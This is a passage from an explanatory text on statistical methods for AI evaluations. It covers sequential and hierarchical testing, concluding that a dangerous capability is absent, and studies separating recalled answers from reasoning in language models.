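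Vuong's test can be much more cautious than a likelihood ratio. For a score of 30 out of 40 and fixed predictions of 80% and 40%, the likelihood ratio is about 18,000 to 1, while Vuong's test gives a z of about 2.0 and a p-value of about 0.046. The results differ because the ratio compares exactly 80% with exactly 40%, whereas Vuong's test allows both predictions to be wrong and tests which is closer to the truth. A model with a true accuracy of about 61% would be equally far from both, and a score of 75% on 40 items is only about two standard errors above that. A tester who trusts one of the two predictions to be right should use the ratio, but one who considers them only approximate has good reason to prefer Vuong's test.

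### Items that share a template

All these calculations treat the 40 problems as independent. Testers often produce problems by writing a template, such as "A train travels *x* miles in *y* hours…", and filling in different numbers. A model may then get every version right or every version wrong, depending on whether it can handle the template.

Suppose the 40 problems came from eight templates with five versions each, and the model always succeeds or fails on all five versions together. Then 30 right answers mean that it passed six templates and failed two, and the likelihood ratio is 2⁶/3², or about 7 to 1. The other 32 answers add no evidence, so the ratio of 18,000 to 1, which treats all 40 answers as independent, would be far too high. Real cases usually lie between these extremes. If the correlation between two versions of the same template is 0.3, a standard correction divides the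 number of items by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3, or 2.2. That leaves the equivalent of about 18 independent items and a ratio of very roughly 90 to 1. Answers from repeated runs on the same problem are not independent either.

Hierarchical models, which statisticians in other sciences have used for decades, deal with this by describing how the data are grouped. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, adapted them for AI evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. In their framework, repeated answers belong to items, items to subdomains and subdomains to domains. For the word problems, a simple version would work like this:

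1. Convert success rates to log-odds, so that effects can be added without leaving the range from 0% to 100%.
2. Give the model an overall log-odds of success, and give each template an offset that makes it easier or harder than average.
3. Treat the offsets as draws from a common distribution, and estimate its spread from the data together with everything else.

If all versions of a template tend to succeed or fail together, the estimated spread is large and the overall success rate rightly becomes more uncertain. The common distribution also pulls the estimated success rate of a template with few answers towards the average, which statisticians call partial pooling. Luettgau and colleagues say this keeps estimates stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. This helps when a single AI agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

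The framework can also compare statistical models of the data by estimating how well each would predict new results. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement gives the example of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, on which the tested models solved many tasks either every time or never. A statistical model that allowed for both this extra variation and the agents' reasoning effort predicted the results better than one that allowed only for reasoning effort. To compare computing with recall, a tester would write a hierarchical model for each, with an average accuracy of 80% for computing and 40% for recall, and compare the two in the same way.

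*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways of calculating uncertainty on question-and-answer benchmarks and a benchmark for agents. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates that could make models look significantly different when they weren't. Resampling whole groups of items accounted for the grouping, but on the agent benchmark its estimates of the effect of reasoning shifted about four times as much as the hierarchical estimates when the amount of data changed. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found more variation between repeated evaluations than independent trials would produce, on both a mathematics competition and a benchmark for agents. Allowing for this extra variation barely changed the ranking of the agents, but the usual methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

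No statistical model can make up for a lack of templates. If all 40 problems came from one template, the data would not show how much accuracy varies between templates, and the tester would have to assume a value. Writing eight more templates would help far more than 400 more versions of the first.

### Stopping once the evidence is strong enough

If the model gets the first ten problems right, the ratio is already 1,024 to 1 for computing, and the remaining 30 problems may be a waste of money. A sequential test checks the evidence as results arrive and stops when it reaches a preset limit. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one, the sequential probability ratio test, for quality control in factories during the Second World War. In the word-problem example it works as follows:

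1. Choose two error rates: α, the chance of deciding that the model computes when it recalls, and β, the chance of deciding that it recalls when it computes.
2. Set an upper limit of (1 − β)/α and a lower limit of β/(1 − α). With both error rates at 5%, these are 19 and 1/19.
3. Start with a ratio of 1. Multiply it by 2 after each correct answer and by 1/3 after each wrong one.
4. Stop and choose computing if the ratio reaches the upper limit, stop and choose recall if it reaches the lower limit, and otherwise give the model another problem.

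Five correct answers in a row end the test, because the ratio is then 32. So do three wrong answers in a row, which bring it down to 1/27. To estimate the average length, Wald divided the expected log ratio at the end of the test by the expected log ratio from one item. If the model computes, the test ends at the upper limit 95% of the time and at the lower limit 5% of the time, and each item contributes 0.335 nats on average:

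(0.95 × ln 19 − 0.05 × ln 19) / 0.335 ≈ 8 items.

If the model recalls, each item contributes 0.382 nats towards the lower limit, so the average is about 7 items. Both averages are slightly too low, because the ratio usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it. Adding up the probabilities of the possible sequences gives averages of about 9 and 8. A test with a fixed number of items would need 17 to keep both error rates below 5%, so the sequential test needs about half as many on average. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer items on average under either hypothesis.

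Some runs will still take much longer than average, so testers usually set a maximum number of items and accept that the test may end undecided. Items should be in random order, because a benchmark that starts with its easiest problems would favour computing early on. Items that share a template also make the calculation invalid. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI models that process images understand price charts, has related items of this kind, so its sequential test scores each independent group as one unit. With word problems, the tester could update the ratio once per template.

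A tester who wants a rule only for rejecting recall, not for accepting it, can use Wald's test without a lower limit. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that this version belongs to a newer family of "anytime-valid" tests, whose error rates hold whenever the tester checks the results or stops. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, calls this family the most technically novel development of the period. According to *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026), the average number of items needed to reach a limit of *b* is approximately ln *b* divided by the average evidence per item. With a limit of 20, that is about 9 items if the model computes. If it recalls, the test will usually never reach the limit, so the tester needs to set a maximum number of items.

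The same idea works when the tester wants to estimate accuracy rather than choose between two hypotheses. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the number of items is set in advance. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, instead run a separate bet against every possible accuracy and discard an accuracy once the winnings against it reach 20. The accuracies remaining at any moment form a confidence sequence, which has at least a 95% chance of never excluding the true value, however long the test runs.

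Hsu and Shekhar also use earlier models' answers to choose the most informative questions. On some of their datasets, picking questions at random did better. They trace this partly to wrong predictions about which questions the new model would get right, and partly to the selection rule. If the rule almost never picks some questions, the bets have to be very cautious.

### Concluding that a dangerous capability is absent

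Developers and governments sometimes want to show that a model can't do something, such as help with a cyberattack. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model's success rate is at least a threshold *p*₀, the lowest rate that would matter for safety. The tester claims the capability is absent only after rejecting that hypothesis.

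A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 0.99*ⁿ* chance of failing *n* times in a row, and this chance drops below 5% at *n* = 299.

| Threshold *p*₀ | Independent failures needed, with no successes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Twenty failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 14%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited reports of an absent capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. An underpowered test has too little chance of reaching a conclusion even when that conclusion is true. For example, a model with a success rate of 0.5% is below a threshold of 1%, but it has only a 22% chance of failing 299 times in a row, so a plan to run 299 trials would usually fail to show that it is below the threshold. Testing several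 capabilities at once requires more trials. Under the simple correction described earlier, five capabilities would each need 459 straight failures at a threshold of 1%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also adapt Wald's sequential test to this problem and report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. No valid test at the 5% level can conclude that a rate is below 1% after fewer than 299 straight failures, because a model with a rate of exactly 1% would produce such a run more than 5% of the time. A sequential test can therefore save trials only if the fixed plan it replaces called for more than 299, for instance to allow for an occasional success.

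Choosing the threshold depends partly on a judgement about how the model will be used. Even if a model succeeds on only 0.5% of attempts, someone who can try 1,000 times and recognise a success has a better than 99% chance of getting one. Results close to the threshold are also hard to interpret. Luettgau and colleagues ask why, if the limit is 25%, a score of 25.1% should count as risky and 24.9% as harmless. They recommend basing decisions on the probability that the true rate exceeds the limit.

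Rejecting the null also shows only that success is rare under the test conditions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations establish lower bounds on capability, because a success proves that the system can do the task, but the system may perform much better in other circumstances. A cleverer prompt, better tools or different tasks could raise the success rate. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study when tests on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks, which is needed to claim that a capability is absent. If a model with poor tools fails three hundred times, that is good evidence about that set-up but much weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could achieve.

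### Stopping once the estimate is precise enough

In *Knowing When to Stop* (August 2026), Toby Pilditch of the UK AI Security Institute distinguishes rules that stop testing once there is enough evidence to choose between hypotheses, as Wald's does, from rules that stop once the estimate is precise enough. His software, optstop, uses the second kind, because most evaluators want to know how well a model does and have no particular pair of explanations in mind.

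The software fits a hierarchical model as answers arrive and calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability (97% by default) if the statistical model is right. In his experiments, Pilditch stopped testing when the interval was less than five percentage points wide. The software can stop repeating a single item or stop testing a model on a task altogether. It also stops if the interval is no longer shrinking noticeably, since more data would then add little.

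A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts can look like one that never succeeds. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit. This delays stopping and gives rare successes more time to appear.

Pilditch tried the method on nine combinations of three kinds of score and three levels of performance, each with about 200 items and ten runs per item. He ran every trial and recorded where the software would have stopped. Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the scores by 0.006 on average, and by at most 0.022, on a scale from 0 to 1. When he pooled the nine settings, the average bias was well within his margin of 0.02, although the results for three settings were inconclusive when he tested them individually. None of the nine had a success rate below 1%,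 so this experiment didn't test the safeguard for rare successes, which he checked separately.

The savings depend on how many unnecessary runs the original plan included. Running every item ten times leaves a lot to cut, and Pilditch expects smaller savings from leaner designs. In a separate simulation with right-or-wrong scores, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. He attributes this to small samples and says that the method guarantees the interval's width but not how often it contains the true value. This is a weakness for anyone who plans to use the interval to prove that a score is above or below some limit.

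A precise estimate also takes far more answers than are needed to choose between explanations that are far apart. With independent word problems and an accuracy near 75%, a 97% interval five points wide would take about 1,400 answers, compared with eight or nine for Wald's test. But if the accuracy were 60%, which neither hypothesis predicted, the 1,400 answers would reveal it, whereas Wald's test would pick one of the two hypotheses.

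### Whether the reason for stopping matters

Statisticians have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether stopping early should affect how they read a result, though nobody disputes that it affects significance tests. If a researcher tests at the 0.05 level after each of ten equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, the chance of rejecting a true null is about 19%. With no limit on the number of batches, the researcher is certain to reject it eventually. In a 1963 paper, which Mayo quotes in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, the Bayesians Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage agreed that this happens but held that the data mean the same as if the researcher had planned that number of observations from the start.

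The likelihood school's view follows from the likelihood principle, under which the evidence in the data depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes them. Suppose the model gets 22 of 40 problems right and the last answer is wrong. If the tester had planned on 40 problems, the p-value against recall is 0.039. If the tester had planned to continue until the eighteenth wrong answer, it is 0.028, because the plan changes which results count as "at least as extreme". The likelihood ratio is 92 to 1 for recall in both cases. Members of the school find it absurd that evidence about a model should depend on what the tester would have done if the answers had been different.

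Mayo objects that a measure which leaves out the stopping rule also leaves out how easily the method could have produced a misleading result. By her standard, a researcher who keeps collecting data until the results look good has not seriously tested the claim, and she complains that a Bayes factor gives no direct grounds for this criticism.

Her objection is weakest for a likelihood ratio between two sharp hypotheses, because of the limit described earlier. If the model recalls, a tester who keeps adding problems in the hope of showing that it computes still has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 to 1. But weak evidence is easy to produce, because even a model that recalls has a 40% chance of getting the first problem right, and the tester could then stop with a ratio of 2 to 1.

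Mayo has a stronger case when the rival hypothesis is composite. If "recall" means any accuracy from 30% to 50%, the Bayes factor compares computing with an average over that range, and the limit on misleading results also holds only on average. If the true accuracy is 50%, misleading results in favour of computing can be more common than the limit allows. Chugg and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to compare computing with whichever accuracy in the recall range best fits the data. The limit then holds for every accuracy in the range, but the test needs more data.

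Neither school's calculations work if the tester invents the hypothesis after seeing the answers. The hypothesis "the model was always going to get exactly these 30 problems right and these ten wrong" gives the data a probability of 1, so the data favor it over recall by more than 100 trillion to one. A Bayesian would answer that such a hypothesis should have tiny prior odds, and Mayo would answer that the test had no chance of refuting it. Both would be satisfied if the tester had registered the hypotheses, the weights and the stopping rule before starting.

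Early stopping also distorts the observed accuracy, even when it leads to the right choice. A model that computes with 80% accuracy has a one in three chance of getting the first five problems right and ending Wald's test with a perfect score. The tester can then report that the data favour computing by 32 to 1, but shouldn't report that the model is 100% accurate.

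## Recall or reasoning: tests that separate the two

The word problems with changed numbers were an invented example, but researchers have run many real tests of this kind. They alter the items so that a model that recalls its answers should behave differently from one that works them out. One of the first disputes over such tests to draw attention was about analogies.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

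*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with people on four kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, the solver sees how one string of letters changes and must change a second string in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer on these problems were 1.76 times those of 57 students. On a new type of puzzle made of digits in a three-by-three grid, its odds were 1.88 times those of 40 students, though the best student got every problem right. GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same types of letter problem, with a correlation of 0.7. Webb and colleagues took these results as evidence that GPT-3 could reason by analogy.

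Critics proposed that GPT-3 did well because the problems resembled its training text, which must have contained the alphabet many times. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested this with made-up alphabets, some with reordered letters and others with symbols such as % in place of letters. One shuffled alphabet from the dispute begins x y l k w b f z t n j. In that alphabet, if x y l k becomes x y l w, then f z t n should become f z t j. Performance should stay about the same with the new order if the solver understands the relation, but drop if it depends on familiar sequences.

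*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) had already made this pair of predictions for altered tasks in general. The models it tested, including GPT-4, mostly did better than chance on the altered tasks but worse than on the usual versions, a result that fits neither pure recall nor pure reasoning.

Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 136 people, according to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026). Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that people did about as well with the new alphabets as with the usual one, but that the GPT models did substantially worse.

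Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied with a third explanation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. The models might have understood the analogy but failed at the counting. Finding the letter after n in a shuffled alphabet requires locating n in a list, and language models of the time were bad at counting through lists. A tool for counting should bring their scores back up if counting was the obstacle, but not if they could only handle familiar material, because the problems would be just as unfamiliar with the tool.

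Without a tool, GPT-4 did much worse than people. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people, with no significant difference (p = 0.50). GPT-4 used code without being told to, and only to look up the positions of letters.

This is good evidence against the idea that GPT-4 could solve only problems like those in its training text. It is weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle, because the two conditions also differed in how GPT-4 answered. In the condition without code, the prompt told it to give only the answer, while in the condition with code it usually reasoned step by step first. The written reasoning could have produced some or all of the improvement, and a third condition, with written reasoning but no code, would have shown how much. Webb and colleagues also scored the condition with code by hand and so used only 120 problems, too few to establish that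 GPT-4 and people were equally good.

Both sides could accept that GPT-4 failed these problems when it had to answer immediately and without tools. They disagreed about whether keeping track of positions is part of reasoning by analogy or a separate demand that got in the way. More data of the same kind would not settle this, because the claim about analogy was never precise enough to include or exclude keeping track of positions.

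The dispute is now mostly of historical interest because it predates "reasoning models", which by default write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. GPT-4's results are therefore a poor guide to how these models would do on the shuffled alphabets, and it isn't clear whether anybody has tested them on those. The benchmark *I-RAVEN-X* (2025) tests reasoning models on analogies, but it doesn't use letter strings.

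### Two edits with opposite predictions

Shuffling the alphabet made the problems unfamiliar, but it also made them harder, which is why the counting explanation was plausible. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used two edits that should hardly change a problem's difficulty. The researchers tested three open-weight reasoning models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The models sometimes gave the right answer even when the researchers stopped them from writing any reasoning. They might have calculated the answer internally or remembered it, since the problems come from GSM8K, a benchmark the models had probably seen in training.

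| Edit | Prediction if the model recalls | Prediction if the model works out the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Change one number so that the answer changes | It still gives the old answer | It stops giving the old answer |
| Reword the problem and keep the answer | It may fail | It still gives the right answer |

Using both edits guards against being misled by a model that any change would confuse. Such a model would stop giving the old answer after the first edit, as a reasoner would, but would fail after the second, as a memoriser would.

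Liu and colleagues made these edits only to problems that the model had solved without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. The results for the largest model in three of the languages were:

| Language | Old answer after a changed number, without written reasoning | The same, with written reasoning | Right answer after rewording, without written reasoning | The same, with written reasoning |
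|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |
| Japanese | 47% | 26% | 85% | 98% |
| Swahili | 37% | 22% | 83% | 92% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised some answers but mostly recompute them. The rates at which the models gave old answers probably overstate memorisation. About 10% of the changed problems have the same answer as before, so a model that solved them correctly would seem to be recalling the answer. In English, if the largest model solved all of these, it gave the old answer to about a quarter of the other changed problems without written reasoning and about a tenth with it.

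The evidence for recomputing is weaker than it looks, because the score for the changed problems measures only whether the model repeated the old answer. A model that gave a different wrong answer would count as a success. The rewording results make it unlikely that the models were simply confused, but they don't rule out recall, because a model could recognise a reworded problem and remember its answer.

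The fall to 81% after rewording could also have happened without recall. The researchers had picked problems the model had already answered correctly, perhaps sometimes by luck, so even a model that never recalls answers would probably do a little worse the second time. A more informative test would sort the answers to the changed problems into three groups: the old answer, which recall predicts; the new correct answer, which reasoning predicts; and anything else, which confusion predicts.

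### Riddles that nobody had seen

Writing new items avoids the question of whether a model recognises an edited one. Hu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, did this with xiehouyu, which are two-part Chinese riddles. The speaker gives the first part and the listener supplies the second, which often depends on a pun. "Confucius moves house" leads to "nothing but books", and because the Chinese words for "book" and "lose" sound alike, the saying means that somebody keeps losing. Linguistics students wrote new riddles with such puns, and the researchers kept 243. They compared these with rare riddles from a dictionary, asking models and more than 100 native speakers to choose each riddle's meaning from four options.

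A solver that works out its answers should score about the same on two equally hard sets, while one that recalls some of the existing, rare riddles should do better on those. People scored 71.5% on the rare riddles and 68.6% on the new ones, so the two sets seem about equally hard for people. Six leading Chinese models averaged 90.6% on the rare riddles and 67.0% on the new ones, a gap of 23.6 points. For six models from American companies, the average gap was 5.1 points. The Chinese models also produced about 41% more text on the new riddles than on the rare ones, compared with 2% more for the American models. One might expect this if the Chinese models recalled many of the rare riddles and had to work on the others.

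Hu and colleagues say that the gap gives only a lower bound on memorisation, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose a model recalls a share *m* of the existing riddles and gets a share *r* right when it can't recall the answer. It then scores *m* + (1 − *m*)*r* on existing riddles and *r* on new ones, so the gap is

*m*(1 − *r*).

A model that is better at working out riddles gains less from recalling them. If the two sets are equally hard and the model recalls easy and hard riddles equally often, dividing the gap by 1 − *r* estimates the share of riddles it recalls.

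| Model | Rare existing riddles | New riddles | Gap, in points | Estimated share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-m2.5 | 83.7% | 45.0% | 39 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8% | 64.9% | 31 | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 77.7% | 10 | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2% | 72.3% | 8 | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4% | 92.6% | 0 | 0% |

MiniMax has the largest gap, but DeepSeek probably recalls more. For Gemini 3 Flash, even a ten-point gap would mean recalling nearly half of the rare riddles.

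The zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro is very uncertain. The model made so few mistakes on either set that, allowing for chance, it could have recalled about four in ten of the existing riddles and still produced these scores. The test does show that it can answer new riddles, and better than people do.

The new riddles may not have been entirely new to a model that relies on recall, because the students based most of them on existing riddles and reused the same pairs of similar-sounding words. Having memorised the old pun could help a model with the new one, which would shrink the gap further. The three wrong options were chosen at random from the answers to other riddles, so a model could sometimes pick the right option without finding the pun. When Hu and colleagues asked three other Chinese models to explain riddles, the models identified the word behind the pun in only 64% to 78% of cases.

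### Hiding a language behind a cipher

Testers can disguise old material so that a model doesn't recognise it, instead of writing new material. Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026), in *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, showed models sentences in an unnamed language with English translations, and asked about the language's grammar, such as whether numerals come before or after nouns. The test covered 195 languages, and the correct answers came from a database compiled by linguists. A model might work out the grammar from the sentences, or it might recognise the language and recall its grammar. Three models could name 59% to 80% of the languages after seeing 16 sentence pairs.

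A model that works out the grammar by comparing sentences with their translations should do worse if the testers remove the translations or shuffle them so that they no longer match, while a model that recognises the language should hardly be affected. With up to 128 pairs of sentences, neither change moved the accuracy of the two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, by more than 0.6 points. The third model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did about as well when given only the name of the language as it did with any number of sentences.

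Zhang and colleagues then replaced the letters of the unnamed language with other letters. Their first cipher, like Pfungst's small blinders, hid too little. It only rearranged the letters within each language's own alphabet, and most languages written in Latin script have a distinctive set of accented letters, so Qwen still recognised a few languages. A better cipher, which also replaced the accents, cut the share of languages Gemma could name from 64% to zero, and Qwen's from 58% to less than 1%.

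With the languages disguised, the translations began to matter. When the researchers shuffled the translations, Gemma's accuracy with 128 pairs fell by 5.3 points and Qwen's by 6.1. A tester whose only rival hypothesis was recall could have stopped here and concluded that the models were working out the grammar.

But the models might also have been applying English grammar to the unnamed language. The two languages have the same answer on 62% of the questions, so copying English would often look like successful reasoning. To distinguish copying from reasoning, Zhang and colleagues replaced the English translations with translations into 14 other languages and looked at the questions on which the translation language and the unnamed language have different answers. Translations should make a model give the unnamed language's answer more often if it works out the grammar, and the translation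 language's answer more often if it copies.

The models copied answers from the translation language. Of the languages where the verb doesn't come last, Gemma answered that it does for 74% when shown Japanese translations, compared with 15% when shown none. Across all questions, translations made Gemma 20 percentage points more likely to give the translation language's answer, and Qwen 14 points more likely. They did not make either model more likely to give the right answer for the unnamed language.

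In a final test, the researchers dropped the cipher, used 24 languages that none of the models could identify, and asked about a much wider range of grammatical features. Neither open-weight model did better than always giving the answer most common among the world's languages, which is right 74.8% of the time. Some features may not have appeared in the sample sentences, and even a perfect reasoner could not have found those. The grammar results with the cipher also come only from the two open-weight models, so they don't show what a larger system could do.

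Removing evidence is a simpler test than disguising it. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) used 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver learns a language's rules from translated examples. They removed one example from each puzzle, where possible choosing one with a word that appeared nowhere else and was needed to answer a question. They also told the models to decline any question they couldn't answer from what was left.

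The three models tested rarely declined to answer. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash scored at least as well on a reduced version that it had itself judged unsolvable as on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, it scored 70% on the original and 90% on the reduced version. These comparisons are rough, because most questions in a puzzle don't depend on the missing example and each model tried each version only once.

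The results are still hard to explain if Gemini used only the examples it was given. It might have remembered the published answers, already known something about the language, or guessed the missing word from related forms. Majmudar and Filatova say that their test doesn't separate these explanations, just as Pfungst's first experiment couldn't show which signal Hans used.

### When the right answer is an improbable one

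All these tests treat recall as something a model either does or doesn't do with a particular item. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) instead predicts that a language model's training to guess the next piece of text affects everything it does, including tasks where the probability of the text shouldn't matter. Reversing the order of the words in a sentence, for instance, takes the same steps whether the result is an ordinary sentence or gibberish. A model that simply follows the steps should be equally accurate in both cases, whereas one affected by its training should be more accurate when the correct answer is a probable piece of text.

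Mitchell recounts that GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was improbable. McCoy's group repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate and needed less reasoning when the answer was probable. o1 is an old model by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the effect in current systems is an open question.

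This effect can occur even when a model has never seen the answer, because an ordinary sentence can be probable without appearing in the training text. Even if a tester rules out recall of the answers by writing entirely new items, the score could still depend on how ordinary the correct answers look.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, looked for a similar influence within a single chain of reasoning. They used OLMo 2, an open model with searchable training text. For each token (a word or part of a word) in selected steps, they took the 20 most probable candidates and checked whether the model preferred those that most often followed the preceding words in its training text. They also checked for associations with words further back, in the question and in the model's own answer.

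In one case the model had to count how often a fruit appeared in a list. It went through the list item by item but gave the wrong total, 5. The preference for "5" closely followed how often that number comes after "appearing" in the training text. Li and colleagues attribute up to 67% of wrong tokens to the words just before them.

The same model solved 82.0% of ordinary school mathematics problems and only 25.6% of versions with rarer features, such as longer numbers or numbers in base 2. Memorising can't be assumed to explain the whole drop, because calculating with longer numbers is harder for anyone. The token scores have a similar weakness. They are correlations, and a token can be common in the training text because it is usually correct.

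### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can answer correctly without recalling the answer or following the intended reasoning. Mitchell's group studied this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle is about one simple concept, such as horizontal and vertical. A solver may produce the right grid by finding some other pattern without grasping the concept, so the researchers also asked o3 and two other reasoning models to state the rule.

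Mitchell reports that when the models produced correct grids, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people with correct grids. The models' other rules either didn't fit the examples or fitted them without using the intended concept. The models received each colour as a number, and one of Gemini's rules relied on the sizes of these numbers, which had no meaning in the puzzle.

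People also sometimes get the right answer from the wrong rule, so the comparison with them matters. If 10% of people's correct grids came with some other rule, the excess for the models is about 20 percentage points. These models were from 2025, and later ones may do better or worse.

The finding assumes that the rule a model states is the one it used. Mitchell defends this assumption by pointing out that a model's stated rule almost always described the grid it had produced, whether or not the grid was correct. That is some evidence, but a model could also produce a grid in another way and then make up a rule to fit it.

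The cipher study gives a reason to be careful about assuming that a model used the rule it states. Gemma, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Luna quoted example sentences to support their answers about as often when the translations didn't match the sentences as when they did. Gemma once explained the English word "issues" with words from a recipe. A stronger test for ConceptARC would add a grid on which the intended rule and the model's stated rule give different results. If the model then followed its stated rule, that would be much better evidence that it had used that rule all along.

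Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When the models saw the puzzles as images, they got many grids wrong, but they sometimes stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it because they had misjudged something like the grid's size. This resembles the counting explanation for the shuffled alphabet.

### What a mixture would predict

Recall and reasoning are rival explanations of a single answer, but a model might recall some answers and work out others. It might also recall parts of an answer and reason with them, as people do when they use multiplication tables in a long calculation. So evidence that a model saw the test in training, such as the comparison of published and shuffled orders described earlier, doesn't show that it recalled any particular answer.

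These results are easier to explain if models both recall and reason. GPT-4 did better than chance on altered tasks but worse than on the usual ones. The multilingual models gave the old answer to a minority of the changed problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 seems to have recalled most of the rare riddles, but it also got 65% of the new ones right, where guessing would give 25%. The proportions of recall and reasoning differ so much between models and tasks that it makes little sense to ask which one language models do in general.

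A mixture of recall and reasoning can explain any score, so it is testable only if it makes predictions that neither pure hypothesis makes. Suppose a model has stored the answers to 30% of a set of published problems and works out the rest with 80% accuracy. It also still recognises a stored problem when one number has changed, and the answers are open-ended numbers, so guessing hardly ever succeeds.

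| Hypothesis | Published problems right | Changed problems right | Old answer to changed problems | New problems right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out every answer | 80% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Only recalls, with 86% of answers stored | 86% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Recalls 30% and works out the rest | 86% | 56% | 30% | 80% |

If a model mixes recall and reasoning, it should score lower on changed problems than on new ones, because the stored answers mislead it. If it relies on only one of the two, the scores should be the same.

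A tester can also use one part of the table to predict another. If a model gives the old answer to 30% of the changed problems and the right answer to 56%, it is right on 80% of the rest (56 out of 70). With those numbers fixed, the mixture predicts 80% on new problems and 86% on published ones. If the model gets only 60% of the new problems right, that is evidence against this version of the mixture too.

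These predictions depend on how the model combines recall and reasoning. If a changed number stops the model from recognising a problem, it will reason through all the changed problems and get 80% of them right. The only sign of recall will then be the six-point gap between its scores on published and new problems, and detecting a gap of that size takes hundreds of problems.

Recall and calculation might also compete on every problem. If so, a model that attempts the same changed problem ten times should give the old answer only some of the time. If the model has instead stored only some of the answers, it should give the old answer nearly every time on those problems and hardly ever on the others. Both patterns could produce the same average, so testers need to report the results for each problem separately. By examining the internals of small networks, researchers have found stored and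 general solutions side by side, as a later section describes.

Even a detailed mixture of recall and reasoning may leave out the right explanation. The cipher study would have reached the wrong conclusion by considering only those two, because the models were copying the grammar of the translations. The puzzle-solvers that used the wrong rule were not recalling answers either. A separate count of answers that none of the hypotheses predicted is therefore useful. If there are many and they resemble each other, they may suggest the next rival to test.

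## How agents fail on long tasks

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running code and using other tools, fail more often on tasks that take people longer. Researchers have been debating the cause since May 2025. Several of their explanations include an exact curve for how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has published the results of tens of thousands of attempts, so anyone can compare the curves with the data.

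### METR's time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had people and agents attempt the same 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Another, writing a program to convert data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the skilled people who completed it, or a researcher's estimate if there were no such times. Each agent attempted each task about eight times.

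An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It doesn't measure how long the agent itself works. To estimate it, Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve to each agent's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls. Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve. Kwa and colleagues adapted it from methods for testing people and did not derive it from a theory of how agents fail.

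The fitted curve also gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), so it depends on the shape of the curve as well as the data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of the paper, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes.

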